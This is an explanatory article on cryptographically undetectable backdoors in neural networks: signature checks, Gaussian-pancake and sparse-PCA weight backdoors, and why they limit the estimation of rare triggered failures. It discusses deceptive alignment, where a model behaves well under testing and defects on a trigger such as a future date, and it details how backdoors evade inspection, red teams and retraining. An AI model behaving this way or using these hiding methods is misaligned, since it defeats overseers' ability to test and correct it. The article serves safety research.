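# Undetectable backdoors in neural networks and the limits of estimating rare triggered failures

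## Rare triggered failures and the cryptography used to hide them

A backdoor in a neural network is a change that makes the network behave differently on certain inputs and normally on almost all others. An attacker can insert one by corrupting the training data, tampering with the random numbers used in training, or editing the finished weights. Security researchers have long built backdoors and tested ways to find them. More recently, cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, that some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient inspection.

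These proofs matter for AI safety because developers want to know how likely a powerful model is to do something catastrophic, including on inputs too rare to appear in testing. The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of making AI systems behave as intended, wants to estimate that probability from the network's internal structure. If an attacker can hide a failure from every efficient observer, estimating its probability may also be infeasible. That depends on which task each proof shows to be infeasible and how accurate the estimate has to be.

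### The estimation problem

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* starts from an imaginary AI engineering assistant. The assistant is a model M. It receives a project description x and suggests an action M(x), and it must never suggest one that leads to large-scale harm. A second program, the catastrophe detector C, reads the suggested action and outputs 1 if the action is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The inputs come from some probability distribution D. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, state the general problem in the same notation: efficiently estimate

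P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D.

This number is the failure probability of M on D, and it is defined only for a specific D and C. For example, a model that fails only on documents from the future has a failure probability near zero on last year's newspapers and near one on newspapers from 2040.

This approach also makes the large assumption that the detector, C, can recognise failures. Wu and Hilton point out that C can itself be a language model, so "M writes buggy code" can be formally defined as the event that another model reads M's code and answers that it contains a bug. For catastrophes, the Alignment Research Center imagines using a weaker but trusted AI system as C, with more time than M had and the chance to question M about each part of its plan. If M can find harmful actions that the weaker system has no chance of recognising, the failure probability as defined by C may be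 zero for a dangerous model, and a better estimator would not fix this.

The obvious way to estimate the failure probability p is to run M on n random inputs from D and count the failures. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. A million tests without a failure are therefore decent evidence against any failure rate above about three in a million, since a model with that rate would pass them all only 5 percent of the time. They carry very little information about rates below that. A model that fails once in a billion inputs passes all million tests with probability 99.9 percent, and one that fails once in a trillion passes with probability 99.9999 percent, so the result barely favours the second model even though the first fails a thousand times as often. David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the center, writes in his critique *Low Probability Estimation*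 that if a tester can run a model only 10,000 times and sees no failures, rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a trillion remain equally plausible.

Failure rates this small matter partly because of scale. Parulekar and Liu (2026) observe in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that large-scale use can make improbable events eventually certain. A service that handles a billion inputs a day would have a one-in-a-trillion failure about once every three years. The bigger worry is distribution shift, where the inputs a model receives after release differ from those in its tests. Someone searching for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety training, is not sampling from D and can quickly make a very rare input common.

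For this reason D need not be ordinary traffic. Developers use red teams, people or programs that look for inputs that make a model misbehave, and the Alignment Research Center suggests treating the red team's whole procedure as D. If that procedure had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a catastrophic input, the team would almost certainly not find one, but an estimate of that chance would still reveal the weakness.

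The center gives a toy example of how to estimate the probability of an event nobody has seen. Suppose C flags an action only when a numerical representation of it is too large in 20 particular directions at once. Suppose also that researchers studying M find, for each direction, an internal feature that pushes the representation that way and is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, all 20 are active together with probability (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to estimate by sampling.

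The weak point is the assumption of independence. Matolcsi imagines an AI that misbehaves on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, where each property appears twice in 10,000 samples. Multiplying the three rates gives 8 in a trillion. But untrue prompts may well be unkind more often than other prompts are, in which case the real figure could be far higher. That correlation comes from the people who write the prompts, so inspecting the model may not reveal it. The objection is serious when D stands for real traffic, but weaker when a tester has defined D explicitly, because the definition then includes the correlations.

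### Backdoors, triggers and keys

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on held-out applications, but such checks miss odd behaviour on inputs that are rare in the data. A dishonest company can therefore build the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, say in the last digits of the amount requested, guarantees approval, and then sell the trick to applicants.

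A trigger is an input, or a pattern within an input, that sets off the backdoor. The backdoor key is the secret that lets its holder produce triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues formally define a backdoor as two efficient algorithms. The first replaces honest training and returns a classifier h and a key. The second takes an ordinary input x and the key, and returns a new input x′ that is very close to x but that h classifies the opposite way. The key holder can therefore make new triggers from ordinary inputs as needed, without preparing any in advance.

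Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, work with a more bare definition. They compare an original function f with a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer on one particular trigger x*. On inputs from D the two functions may disagree with probability at most ε, a small number:

P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

The bound connects backdoors to the estimation problem. If f never fails, then f* can fail only where the two disagree, so its failure probability on D is at most ε. Any hidden backdoor needs some such limit, because a bank that saw wrong answers on its own test data would reject the classifier. The limit applies to natural inputs, meaning those drawn from a distribution chosen without knowledge of the backdoor key. The input of an applicant who has bought a trigger is not natural, and the classifier fails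 on it every time.

### Deceptive alignment as a kind of backdoor

Alignment researchers worry more about a similar failure with no attacker behind it than about dishonest contractors. Deceptive alignment, a term from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is the possibility that a model behaves well in training in order to act differently later. Hilton's 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* gives the example of a model that checks every input for signs of the current year. The model does what its developers want until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then it does something else entirely. Testers can change the dates on old newspaper articles, but a capable model may notice that the rest of the page does not fit the date and conclude that it is being tested.

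The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a deceptively aligned model to a backdoored network, and a model that would behave well everywhere to the original network. The trigger corresponds to clues that the model has left training. In both cases, the two networks behave the same on nearly every input a tester would think to try, but differently when the trigger is present.

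The main difference between a backdoored network and a deceptively aligned one is that an adversary plants the backdoor, whereas ordinary training would produce the deceptive alignment. To apply a theorem about backdoors to deceptive alignment, one has to treat the training process as the adversary, and the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that this causes problems. An adversary with no restrictions always wins, and any particular restriction may be unrealistic. Christiano and colleagues, for example, require the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger. In deceptive alignment, the trigger instead depends on the model's architecture and training data, so a defence that exploits the randomness may not transfer.

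The difference can also help the defender, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce the delicate cryptographic constructions used in the impossibility proofs. It is unclear how reassuring this is, since trained networks are already hard for people to understand even without cryptography.

Estimating the probability of rare failures appeals to people who worry about deception because even a deceptively aligned model that was good at recognising tests would probably sometimes mistake one for real deployment and take a catastrophic action. This might happen only once in a billion tries, but a benign model would almost never take such an action by accident, because catastrophic actions are complicated. The Alignment Research Center concludes that even quite a rough estimate could distinguish the two.

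An old example of Paul Christiano's, which Matolcsi repeats, shows where this argument fails. RSA-2048 is a published 2,048-bit number, the product of two secret primes. Imagine a model that behaves well until its input contains those primes. It can check proposed factors with one multiplication, so a test that uses false factors never triggers the failure. Any input distribution that testers write down before someone factors the number gives the correct primes an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the failure probability on such a distribution would be too small to act on, though the failure is certain once the factors appear in the news. Matolcsi adds that the center acknowledges the problem and that nobody has yet proposed a solution.

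### Terms from cryptography

Proofs that a backdoor is undetectable use definitions from cryptography. These definitions all involve a security parameter n, a whole number that sets the size of the problem, such as the length of a secret key in bits.

An algorithm is efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in n. Comparing one guess with an n-bit password is efficient because it takes about n steps, but trying every possible password is not, since it takes up to 2ⁿ steps. For n = 256, an algorithm that needs n³ steps finishes after about 17 million steps, which a laptop can do in a moment, while 2²⁵⁶ is a 78-digit number.

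A probability that depends on n is negligible if, for every polynomial, it drops below one over that polynomial once n is large enough. The chance of guessing an n-bit key in one try, 2⁻ⁿ, is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. Cryptographers use this definition because an efficient attacker gets only polynomially many tries, and a negligible chance multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible. The term describes how a probability shrinks as n grows, so it does not apply to a fixed number such as one in a trillion.

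Two distributions are statistically indistinguishable if the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most a negligible amount. For example, a fair coin is statistically indistinguishable from a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + 2⁻ⁿ. A polynomial number of tosses contains almost no information about which coin produced them, so even an observer with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess.

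Computational indistinguishability is a weaker property. It requires only that every efficient algorithm A behave almost identically on samples from the two distributions P and Q:

|P(A outputs 1 on a sample from P) − P(A outputs 1 on a sample from Q)| is negligible.

A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a random n-bit seed into a string of 2n bits, can have output that is computationally indistinguishable from random but statistically very different. There are only 2ⁿ seeds, so the generator can produce at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings, a tiny fraction. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed and almost always tell whether a string came from the generator or was chosen uniformly at random. If the generator is secure, no efficient observer does noticeably better than guessing. Similarly, a computationally hidden backdoor leaves a difference in the weights that enough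 computation would expose, while more computation barely helps detect a statistically hidden one.

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on a typical output. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but recovering them from the product is far harder with any method in public use on ordinary computers. Hilton's example is a hash function, which scrambles an input into a short string of fixed length. Hashing a document is quick, but finding one whose hash starts with a long run of zeros is infeasible. Theorems about backdoors usually depend on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

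A digital signature scheme lets one person sign messages so that anyone can check the signatures. A software company, for example, signs each update with a secret key, and phones check the signature with a matching public key before installing the update. Someone without the secret key cannot efficiently sign a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many messages of their choice. Any one-way function is enough to build such a scheme. Signatures suit backdoors because a valid signature is an input that anyone can recognise but only the key holder can make, and Goldwasser and colleagues built their first undetectable backdoor on them.

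Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still works but its inner workings are hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a precise version of this. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them was obfuscated. For example, one program might compute (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1, with padding to make their lengths match. The definition doesn't directly cover programs that differ on even one input, and it doesn't guarantee that a password written into a program stays secret. Cryptographers can still do a surprising amount with it. Christiano and colleagues note that Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied hardness assumptions.

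### Four tasks that "detection" runs together

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean several different tasks. One is deciding, from the network alone, whether it has a backdoor. Another is producing a trigger. A third, run-time detection, is deciding whether a given input is a trigger when it arrives. Estimating a failure probability differs from all three because the answer is a number that depends on D and C.

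Wu and Hilton consider a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular string is infeasible, but the probability of that string is easy to estimate if one treats the hash as random. A backdoored network could use the same idea by hashing its input, comparing the result with a fixed string s, and doing something catastrophic if they match. In this example, the network is not obfuscated, and the input distribution D consists of long random inputs.

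| Task | What the defender has | What the defender must produce | The hash-checking network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling whether a network has a backdoor | The network | Yes or no | Easy: the comparison with s is in plain view |
| Finding a trigger | The network | An input that sets off the backdoor | Infeasible: it requires inverting SHA-256 |
| Recognising a trigger | The network and one input | Yes or no for that input | Easy: compute one hash and compare |
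| Estimating the failure probability | The network, D and C | A number | Easy: about 2⁻²⁵⁶ |

If the attacker hides the comparison well enough, telling whether a network has a backdoor also becomes infeasible. Christiano and colleagues turn to run-time detection in this situation. A defender who cannot judge a network in advance might still detect the trigger when it arrives and refuse to act on the output. However, detecting triggers would not provide a failure probability. The defender would have to estimate how often the alarm goes off instead of how often M fails, and if the alarm goes off once in a trillion inputs, sampling is as useless as before.

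Solving some of the tasks helps with others. Someone who has a trigger and knows how the network should behave can prove that something is wrong. If the failure probability on D is as high as one in a thousand, a few thousand random inputs from D will very likely include a failure. The hard cases for all four tasks are those where failures are too rare to find by sampling.

Whether estimating the failure probability is easier than detecting a backdoor depends on how accurate the estimate must be. The Alignment Research Center describes a family of functions on N possible inputs. Half of them output 0 everywhere and the other half output 1 on exactly one input, so the failure probability is either 0 or 1/N. No efficient method can tell which half a given function belongs to. Always answering 1/(2N), without examining the function, gives an error of 1/(2N), which is tiny when N is large. But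 an estimate within a factor of two must be 0 for the harmless functions and at least 1/(2N) for the others. Producing such estimates would distinguish the two halves, which by assumption no efficient method can do.

Accurate estimation for arbitrary efficient programs is at least NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of search problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. The center accepts this and aims only for estimates good enough to expose a model that would act catastrophically on purpose. It hopes to produce them by using information about how training produced the network. A proof that backdoors are undetectable rules out any efficient estimator precise enough to distinguish 0 from 1/N in a case like this one, but it does not rule out an estimator that is allowed an error of 1/N.

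## Hiding a backdoor from someone who can only query the network

A bank that rents its loan classifier as an online service can submit applications and read the decisions, but it never sees the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that with only this access, the bank cannot detect a well-made backdoor in any kind of classifier. Their proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. But someone who can read the network can easily spot the backdoor they construct, so the result is much less of a threat to estimators that work from the weights.

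### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two procedures for producing a classifier. Train, the honest procedure that the bank asked for, takes labelled examples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier h, which outputs +1 or −1. Backdoor, the attacker's procedure, returns a classifier h̃ and the backdoor key.

Both procedures involve random choices, so each gives a distribution over classifiers. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every D, no efficient algorithm can tell classifiers made by Backdoor from classifiers made by Train. In the black-box version, the observer A can only submit inputs and read the answers, though A may choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. The requirement is that

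|P(A outputs 1 when querying h) − P(A outputs 1 when querying h̃)| is negligible.

In the white-box version, A receives the complete description of the classifier, including its weights.

Whether a backdoor is undetectable therefore depends on what an honest seller would have delivered. An unexplained extra module reveals a backdoor only if Train never produces such a module. The definition also requires triggers to be vanishingly rare in D, since an observer could otherwise detect the backdoor by measuring the extra mistakes.

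### A network that checks for signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler backdoor that uses a checksum. The attacker picks a secret string v of n random bits and divides the input's coordinates into n groups. For each group, the network counts the coordinates that are not negative and records 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. If the n bits match v, the network outputs the sign of one reserved coordinate instead of its normal answer. The attacker can turn any input into a trigger by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate per group and setting the sign of the reserved one.

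This already hides the backdoor from an observer who can only query the network. Each query tests one possible value of v, so q queries find v with probability at most q/2ⁿ, regardless of the observer's computing power. But v is written into the network, so anyone who reads the network can make triggers. Anyone who knows the grouping can also work out v from a single trigger. Digital signatures fix both problems.

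In the signature version, the attacker generates a pair of keys, builds the public verification key into the network and keeps the secret signing key as the backdoor key. The network reads every input as three parts (w, y, σ). Most of the input is w, y is one bit, and σ is the n bits where a signature would go. The backdoored classifier is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

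Suppose +1 means the bank approves the loan. The key holder takes any application, sets y to 0, signs (w, 0) and writes the signature into the σ positions. An honest application also has values in those positions, but they aren't a valid signature, so the network classifies it normally.

At most n + 1 bits change, which can be a tiny part of a large input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 255. An attacker could store a 512-bit signature and y in the lowest bit of 513 of those values. That would change at most about 0.34% of the values, each by 1, which nobody would see.

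### Why noticing a difference would mean forging a signature

Suppose an efficient observer A could tell h̃ from h by querying. The two classifiers give the same answer on every input without a valid signature, so A learns nothing about which one it is querying until it submits a validly signed input. A's advantage over guessing is therefore at most the probability that it submits one.

A forger could use A to forge a signature. The forger, who has the verification key but not the signing key, trains an honest classifier h, attaches the signature check to it and lets A query the result. This is possible because checking a signature requires only the verification key. The forger tests each of A's queries and stops at the first one with a valid signature, which is a forgery. If the signature scheme is secure, the forger succeeds with negligible probability, so A's advantage must also be negligible.

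The argument still works if the forger gives A the whole network, because the forger built it without any secrets. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore get a stronger result than black-box undetectability. Even with a full description of h̃, no efficient algorithm without the backdoor key can find an input on which h̃ and h differ. Red teams therefore can't efficiently find a trigger, whether they use the weights to guide their search or just try many inputs.

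Any one-way function is enough to build a secure signature scheme, so the theorem implies that if one-way functions exist, there is a black-box undetectable backdoor for every training procedure. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls the existence of one-way functions the minimal cryptographic assumption. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains that the guarantee holds as long as any kind of cryptography is possible. However, a real attacker has to choose a particular signature scheme, and a break in that scheme would expose the backdoors that use it.

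The theorem assumes an observer who sees only the network's answers, not how long they take. Checking a signature takes extra computation, so a real user might find a clue to the backdoor by timing the responses.

### Seeing triggers does not help anyone make new ones

Many experimental backdoors respond to a fixed word or a small image patch, which anyone who sees it can copy. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, notes that a defender can in principle disable a single-word trigger by blocking the word. If the attacker's rule allows endless triggers, however, the attacker can make a new one each time the defender blocks the last.

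The signature backdoor has endless triggers, and seeing some of them does not help someone who lacks the key produce others. Goldwasser and colleagues call this non-replicability and define it by comparing two adversaries. Both have the backdoored network, but only the first can ask the key holder to turn inputs it chooses into triggers. Each tries to find two inputs that are close together but that the network classifies differently. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient adversary of the first kind, some efficient adversary of the second kind does at most negligibly worse.

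The definition compares adversaries because researchers can often find adversarial examples, small changes to an input that flip the output, even in networks that nobody has tampered with. If the definition required new adversarial examples to be impossible to find, it would fail for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. The definition also stops the first adversary from winning by returning an old trigger paired with a new neighbouring input.

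The proof has two cases. If the first adversary's new input has a valid signature, the adversary has forged one. This case requires the scheme to be strongly unforgeable, meaning nobody can find even a second valid signature on a message the key holder has already signed. Otherwise an adversary could replace the signature in an old trigger with another valid one and get a new trigger.

If the new input has no valid signature, the adversary found a weakness that doesn't depend on the signing key. The second adversary can find it too. It generates a new pair of keys, puts the new verification key into the network, and runs the first adversary on this altered network while acting as the key holder. Any unsigned weakness the first adversary finds there also exists in the original network, because the two networks differ only on signed inputs.

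In the bank example, an investigator who seizes a thousand fraudulent applications therefore still cannot make another one. Copying the signature from one application to another fails because the signature covers the rest of the application. Goldwasser and colleagues did not provide this protection for their white-box backdoors, and they left open whether one backdoor could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) used obfuscation to combine the two properties.

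### What someone who reads the network can see

Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the network. In the simplest version, the check is separate code attached to the classifier. Michael Kim, one of the four authors, told Quanta Magazine that it might just be a few lines of Python.

An attacker can also build the signature check out of artificial neurons. Four layers are enough for some signature schemes based on lattices, the regular grids of points used in much of modern cryptography, so a classifier with at least four layers needs no extra depth. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" suggests that such a network would look more natural than one with an arbitrary signature check running alongside it, but does not prove that the backdoor is undetectable to someone who can read the network's weights.

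Someone who recognises the check can read the verification key and use it to test whether an input is a trigger. As Christiano and colleagues point out, the theorem is about extracting a trigger from the model, so it does not rule this out.

An estimator of failure probabilities that only queries the network must behave almost identically on h and h̃, because otherwise it could be used to tell them apart. Importance sampling, one of the two approaches that Wu and Hilton tested, searches for inputs that produce the rare output. If only the signature check produces that output, the search finds nothing, even with access to the weights.

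An estimator that analyses the weights could account for a backdoor without finding a trigger. It could identify the check, work out how rarely natural inputs would pass it, and include that probability in its estimate, much as one can estimate how often a hash takes a particular value without inverting the hash. Hilton describes a similar hope for white-box methods, that researchers would see the branch inside the model and remove it. The signature theorem does not rule this out. Ruling it out would require a backdoor that someone reading the weights cannot recognise, and the same paper constructs some for simple networks.

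### Whether the backdoor survives further training

A bank that receives the finished network might train it a little further on its own data, hoping to disrupt anything hidden inside. Goldwasser and colleagues explain why this usually doesn't disrupt the signature check. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss, a measure of error on the training examples. The bank has no signed inputs, so the check finds no signature on any of its examples.

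Suppose the check's result passes through a ReLU, a unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. When the output is zero, a small change to the check's weights still gives zero, so the gradient for those weights is zero. Training therefore adjusts the rest of the network without changing the check.

The paper also proves, more generally, that an attacker can convert any network N into a network N′ that computes the same function but that gradient descent never changes, whatever the loss function. N′ has one more layer than N and is larger by at most a constant factor. It runs three copies of N and takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight can affect at most one of the three votes, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero for every weight.

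The proof's conditions make this less alarming. It uses units with hard yes-or-no outputs, whose gradients are zero almost everywhere. For that reason, developers normally train networks with units that respond gradually. The proof also requires the loss to depend on the weights only through the network's outputs, which excludes weight decay, a common technique that pulls all the weights towards zero during training.

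The theorem also does not cover methods that change many weights at once without following the gradient. Adding random noise to the weights, for example, could spoil two of the three copies. A bank might also get suspicious if further training had no effect. The signature check alone would attract less attention, because the rest of the network would still learn.

### Installing a check through poisoned data

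In Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, the attacker builds the signature check directly into the network. Kaneko proved that an attacker who can only corrupt training data has less power. In the theorem, a hidden rule V, which Kaneko calls the verifier, decides whether an input is a trigger, and the training procedure learns about V only from a set of inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers. If the resulting model misbehaves on nearly all triggers and almost nothing else, then the training procedure has learned V from those examples. An attacker therefore cannot install a verifier this way if it is too hard to learn, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure to get a working copy of any verifier the attacker does install.

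Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two verifiers of the same form, each with a secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attack's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. Recovering the verifier with a random key is a problem cryptographers believe is hard, and in that case neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

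The defender in Kaneko's theorem needs a representative supply of labelled triggers, and reading the weights does not automatically provide one. Kaneko also notes that reconstructing the verifier is a different task from producing a trigger. The difference matters for signatures because, if a training procedure could learn a verification key from signed examples, the defender could learn it too and use it to recognise triggers, but still could not sign a new one.

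## Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights

A bank that owns its loan classifier can inspect the weights for anything that resembles a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues built two more backdoors that add nothing to the network. The attacker runs the honest training algorithm on the honest data and changes only the random numbers it uses. Both constructions are for small networks with a single hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and training adjusts only what comes after it.

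### A secret direction in the random weights

The first construction uses random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed in 2007. Instead of learning useful features of the input, the method draws many features at random and learns only how to weigh them. For an input x with d coordinates, each feature is

φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

Here g is a list of d independent draws from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and b is a random number between 0 and 1. The product ⟨g, x⟩ multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. The honest algorithm draws m such features, uses any standard method to find output weights w₁, …, wₘ, and classifies x by the sign of

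w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x).

The attacker picks a secret vector s, which is the backdoor key, and draws each g so that ⟨g, s⟩ is very close to a half-integer such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5. The attacker does the rest of the training honestly. To trigger the backdoor, the key holder adds s to the input. If ⟨g, s⟩ = 3.5 for some feature, adding s moves the angle inside the cosine by three and a half turns, so a value of 0.8 becomes −0.8. Every other feature also changes sign, so the weighted sum changes sign and the classification flips. Because the products are only nearly half-integers, the proof assumes that the original sum was not extremely close to zero.

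In directions unrelated to s, the altered weights look like ordinary normal draws. Along s they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are hard to notice because they are close together. If s has 100 nonzero coordinates, its length in this construction is 20 and neighbouring layers are 0.05 apart, while the weights spread over several units. The weights' averages, variances and correlations are almost exactly what ordinary draws would give. The backdoor is only computationally hidden, because an observer with unlimited time could try every direction until the layers appeared.

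The hardness assumption is called continuous learning with errors. An observer receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of normal draws and z is a number between 0 and 1. The observer must decide whether every z is random or every z is the fractional part of γ⟨y, u⟩ plus a little noise, where u is a secret direction and γ is a fixed large number. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient algorithm for this task would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vectors in any lattice. When z is not random, keeping only the pairs with z close to ½ gives the pancakes, because γ⟨y, u⟩ is close to a half-integer for those pairs.

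To see why this hides the backdoor, suppose an efficient observer could tell backdoored networks from honest ones. Someone with a batch of vectors of unknown origin could use them as the first layer, train the output weights as usual and show the observer the network. Normal vectors would make an honest network and pancakes a backdoored one, so the observer's answer would reveal which kind of vectors were in the batch. This holds even if the observer has the training data, because the data do not depend on the key.

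The attacker can keep the change to the input small by giving s few nonzero coordinates. The proof allows d^(1/c) of them for any fixed whole number c. With c = 2, a trigger changes about 388 of the 150,528 values in the photograph from the signature example. But the secret then lies in only 388 dimensions, while the current lattice encryption standards use 512 or more. The theorem describes what happens as d grows, so it does not guarantee that a backdoor in a network of this size would stay hidden from a determined analyst.

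The key holder adds the same vector to every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting the original from the changed version, then use it on any other application.

The backdoor would also pass a check that the contractor followed instructions. Cryptographic methods can prove that someone ran a given algorithm on given data, and here the contractor did run it. To rule out the backdoor, the client would have to supply the random numbers or demand proof that they were honestly drawn. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor survives further training. Developers usually train the first layer as well, which could move the products with s away from half-integers.

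### Extra variance in a ReLU network

The second construction replaces the cosine with a ReLU, so each feature is ⟨g, x⟩ with negative values set to zero. The honest network averages its m features and outputs +1 if the average exceeds a threshold learned from the data. This is a very crude classifier, and Goldwasser and colleagues present it partly as a starting point for further training.

This time the key s is a vector of length 1 with only k nonzero coordinates. The attacker draws weights that have variance 1 in every direction except along s, where the variance is 1 + θ. The key holder makes a trigger by adding λs to the input for some number λ.

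For an input of length 1, the products ⟨g, x⟩ have variance of about 1, and the average feature is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Take θ = 1 and λ = 2. Adding 2s to the input raises the variance by 2² × 2 = 8, to a total of 9. The standard deviation triples, and so does the average feature, to about 1.20. If the threshold is lower than that, the network outputs +1. The key can only raise the average, so it can get a rejected loan approved but not the reverse.

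This key is less powerful than it may seem, because in the example adding almost any vector of length 2 would raise the average to about 0.89, even in an honest network. The key would be more useful if the network first rescaled every input to length 1, because it would still raise the average to about 0.54, while other changes would leave the average near 0.40.

Finding s is an instance of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the search for a direction that involves few coordinates and along which data vary unusually much. Goldwasser and colleagues base its difficulty on the planted clique conjecture, which concerns a network of n people in which each pair are friends with probability ½. In a random network of a million people, the largest group who are all friends with each other almost certainly has fewer than 40 members. Suppose someone secretly picks 200 people and makes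 them all friends. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether this has happened when the planted group is much smaller than √n, which is 1,000 here.

Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch the proof for this construction, and the sketch allows k, the number of nonzero coordinates in s, to be far below √d with a constant θ. In that range, an observer can detect the backdoor by measuring the variance of the weights on each input. Consider a network with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, with θ = 1. If s has 10 equal nonzero coordinates, the weights on those inputs have variance 1.1 instead of 1. With 10,000 units, an observer can measure each variance to within about 0.014, so the ten inputs stand out. If s has 100 equal nonzero coordinates, the variance is 1.01, and the difference is smaller than the measurement error. The attacker therefore needs roughly √m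 nonzero coordinates, or a smaller θ and a larger change to the input.

In 2026, Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues took the idea beyond toy networks. They reported in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that they had used sparse PCA to hide backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers.

### Why an efficient test cannot certify robustness

A classifier is robust if no small change to any input flips its answer. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that undetectable backdoors make robustness hard to certify. Suppose a training algorithm always produces robust classifiers, and an efficient certifier inspects classifiers and is supposed to accept only robust ones. If the training algorithm has an undetectable backdoor, an attacker can produce a classifier in which every input has a small change that triggers the backdoor and flips the answer. The certifier must accept backdoored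 classifiers almost exactly as often as honestly trained ones, since otherwise it would detect the backdoor. If it accepts 99 percent of honestly trained classifiers, it also falsely certifies about 99 percent of backdoored ones.

The signature backdoor works for every training algorithm, so it defeats every certifier that only queries the classifier. To defeat a certifier that reads the weights, the attacker needs a white-box undetectable backdoor for the training algorithm that produces robust classifiers. The random-feature constructions work only for the simple training algorithms they were built for, although program obfuscation extends white-box backdoors to more algorithms.

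A certificate of robustness covers every input, so a single bad input makes it false, whereas a failure probability is an average over D. In the MIT lecture *Backdoors in ML*, Vafa (2026) similarly notes that accuracy describes a model's average-case performance but not its worst case. Suppose every loan application has a trigger close to it, but triggers make up only 10⁻³⁰ of the applications in D. Certifying the backdoored classifier as robust would be badly wrong, but estimating that it almost never fails on D would be right, as it would be for the honest classifier. The argument against certifiers therefore does not rule out estimating failure probabilities on natural inputs.

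### Deep networks with almost unchanged weights

Enough computation would expose the backdoor in either random-feature construction. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa, July 2026) describes a backdoor that even unlimited computation can barely detect. The backdoor also works in networks with many layers, as long as they meet three conditions.

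The first layer must be a random matrix A with normal entries that stays fixed during training and compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number m. Engineers do use random matrices like this to shrink data, because they roughly preserve distances. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255. Developers can train the remaining layers freely, provided these layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. If g stands for all the layers after the first, there must be positive constants a and b such that

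a‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ b‖u − v‖ for all u and v.

The ratio β = b/a is called the distortion.

The limit on distortion excludes many common networks. An ordinary ReLU violates it by turning every negative number into zero, so the network has to use a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01. Later layers cannot compress their input, which rules out a typical image classifier that ends in ten categories. For their demonstration on pictures of clothing, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa therefore used a network that outputs a long numerical description of each image. Today's language models, which train their first layer along with the rest, do not meet the conditions.

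To plant the backdoor, the attacker picks a vector z whose n coordinates are each +1 or −1 at random. The attacker then draws each row of A from the normal distribution, but restricted to rows whose product with z is almost zero. For every input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

The first layer therefore gives nearly the same result for x and x + z, and the later layers can amplify this small difference only by a limited factor. Two different inputs with nearly equal outputs are called a collision, and anyone who has the key z can find one for every input.

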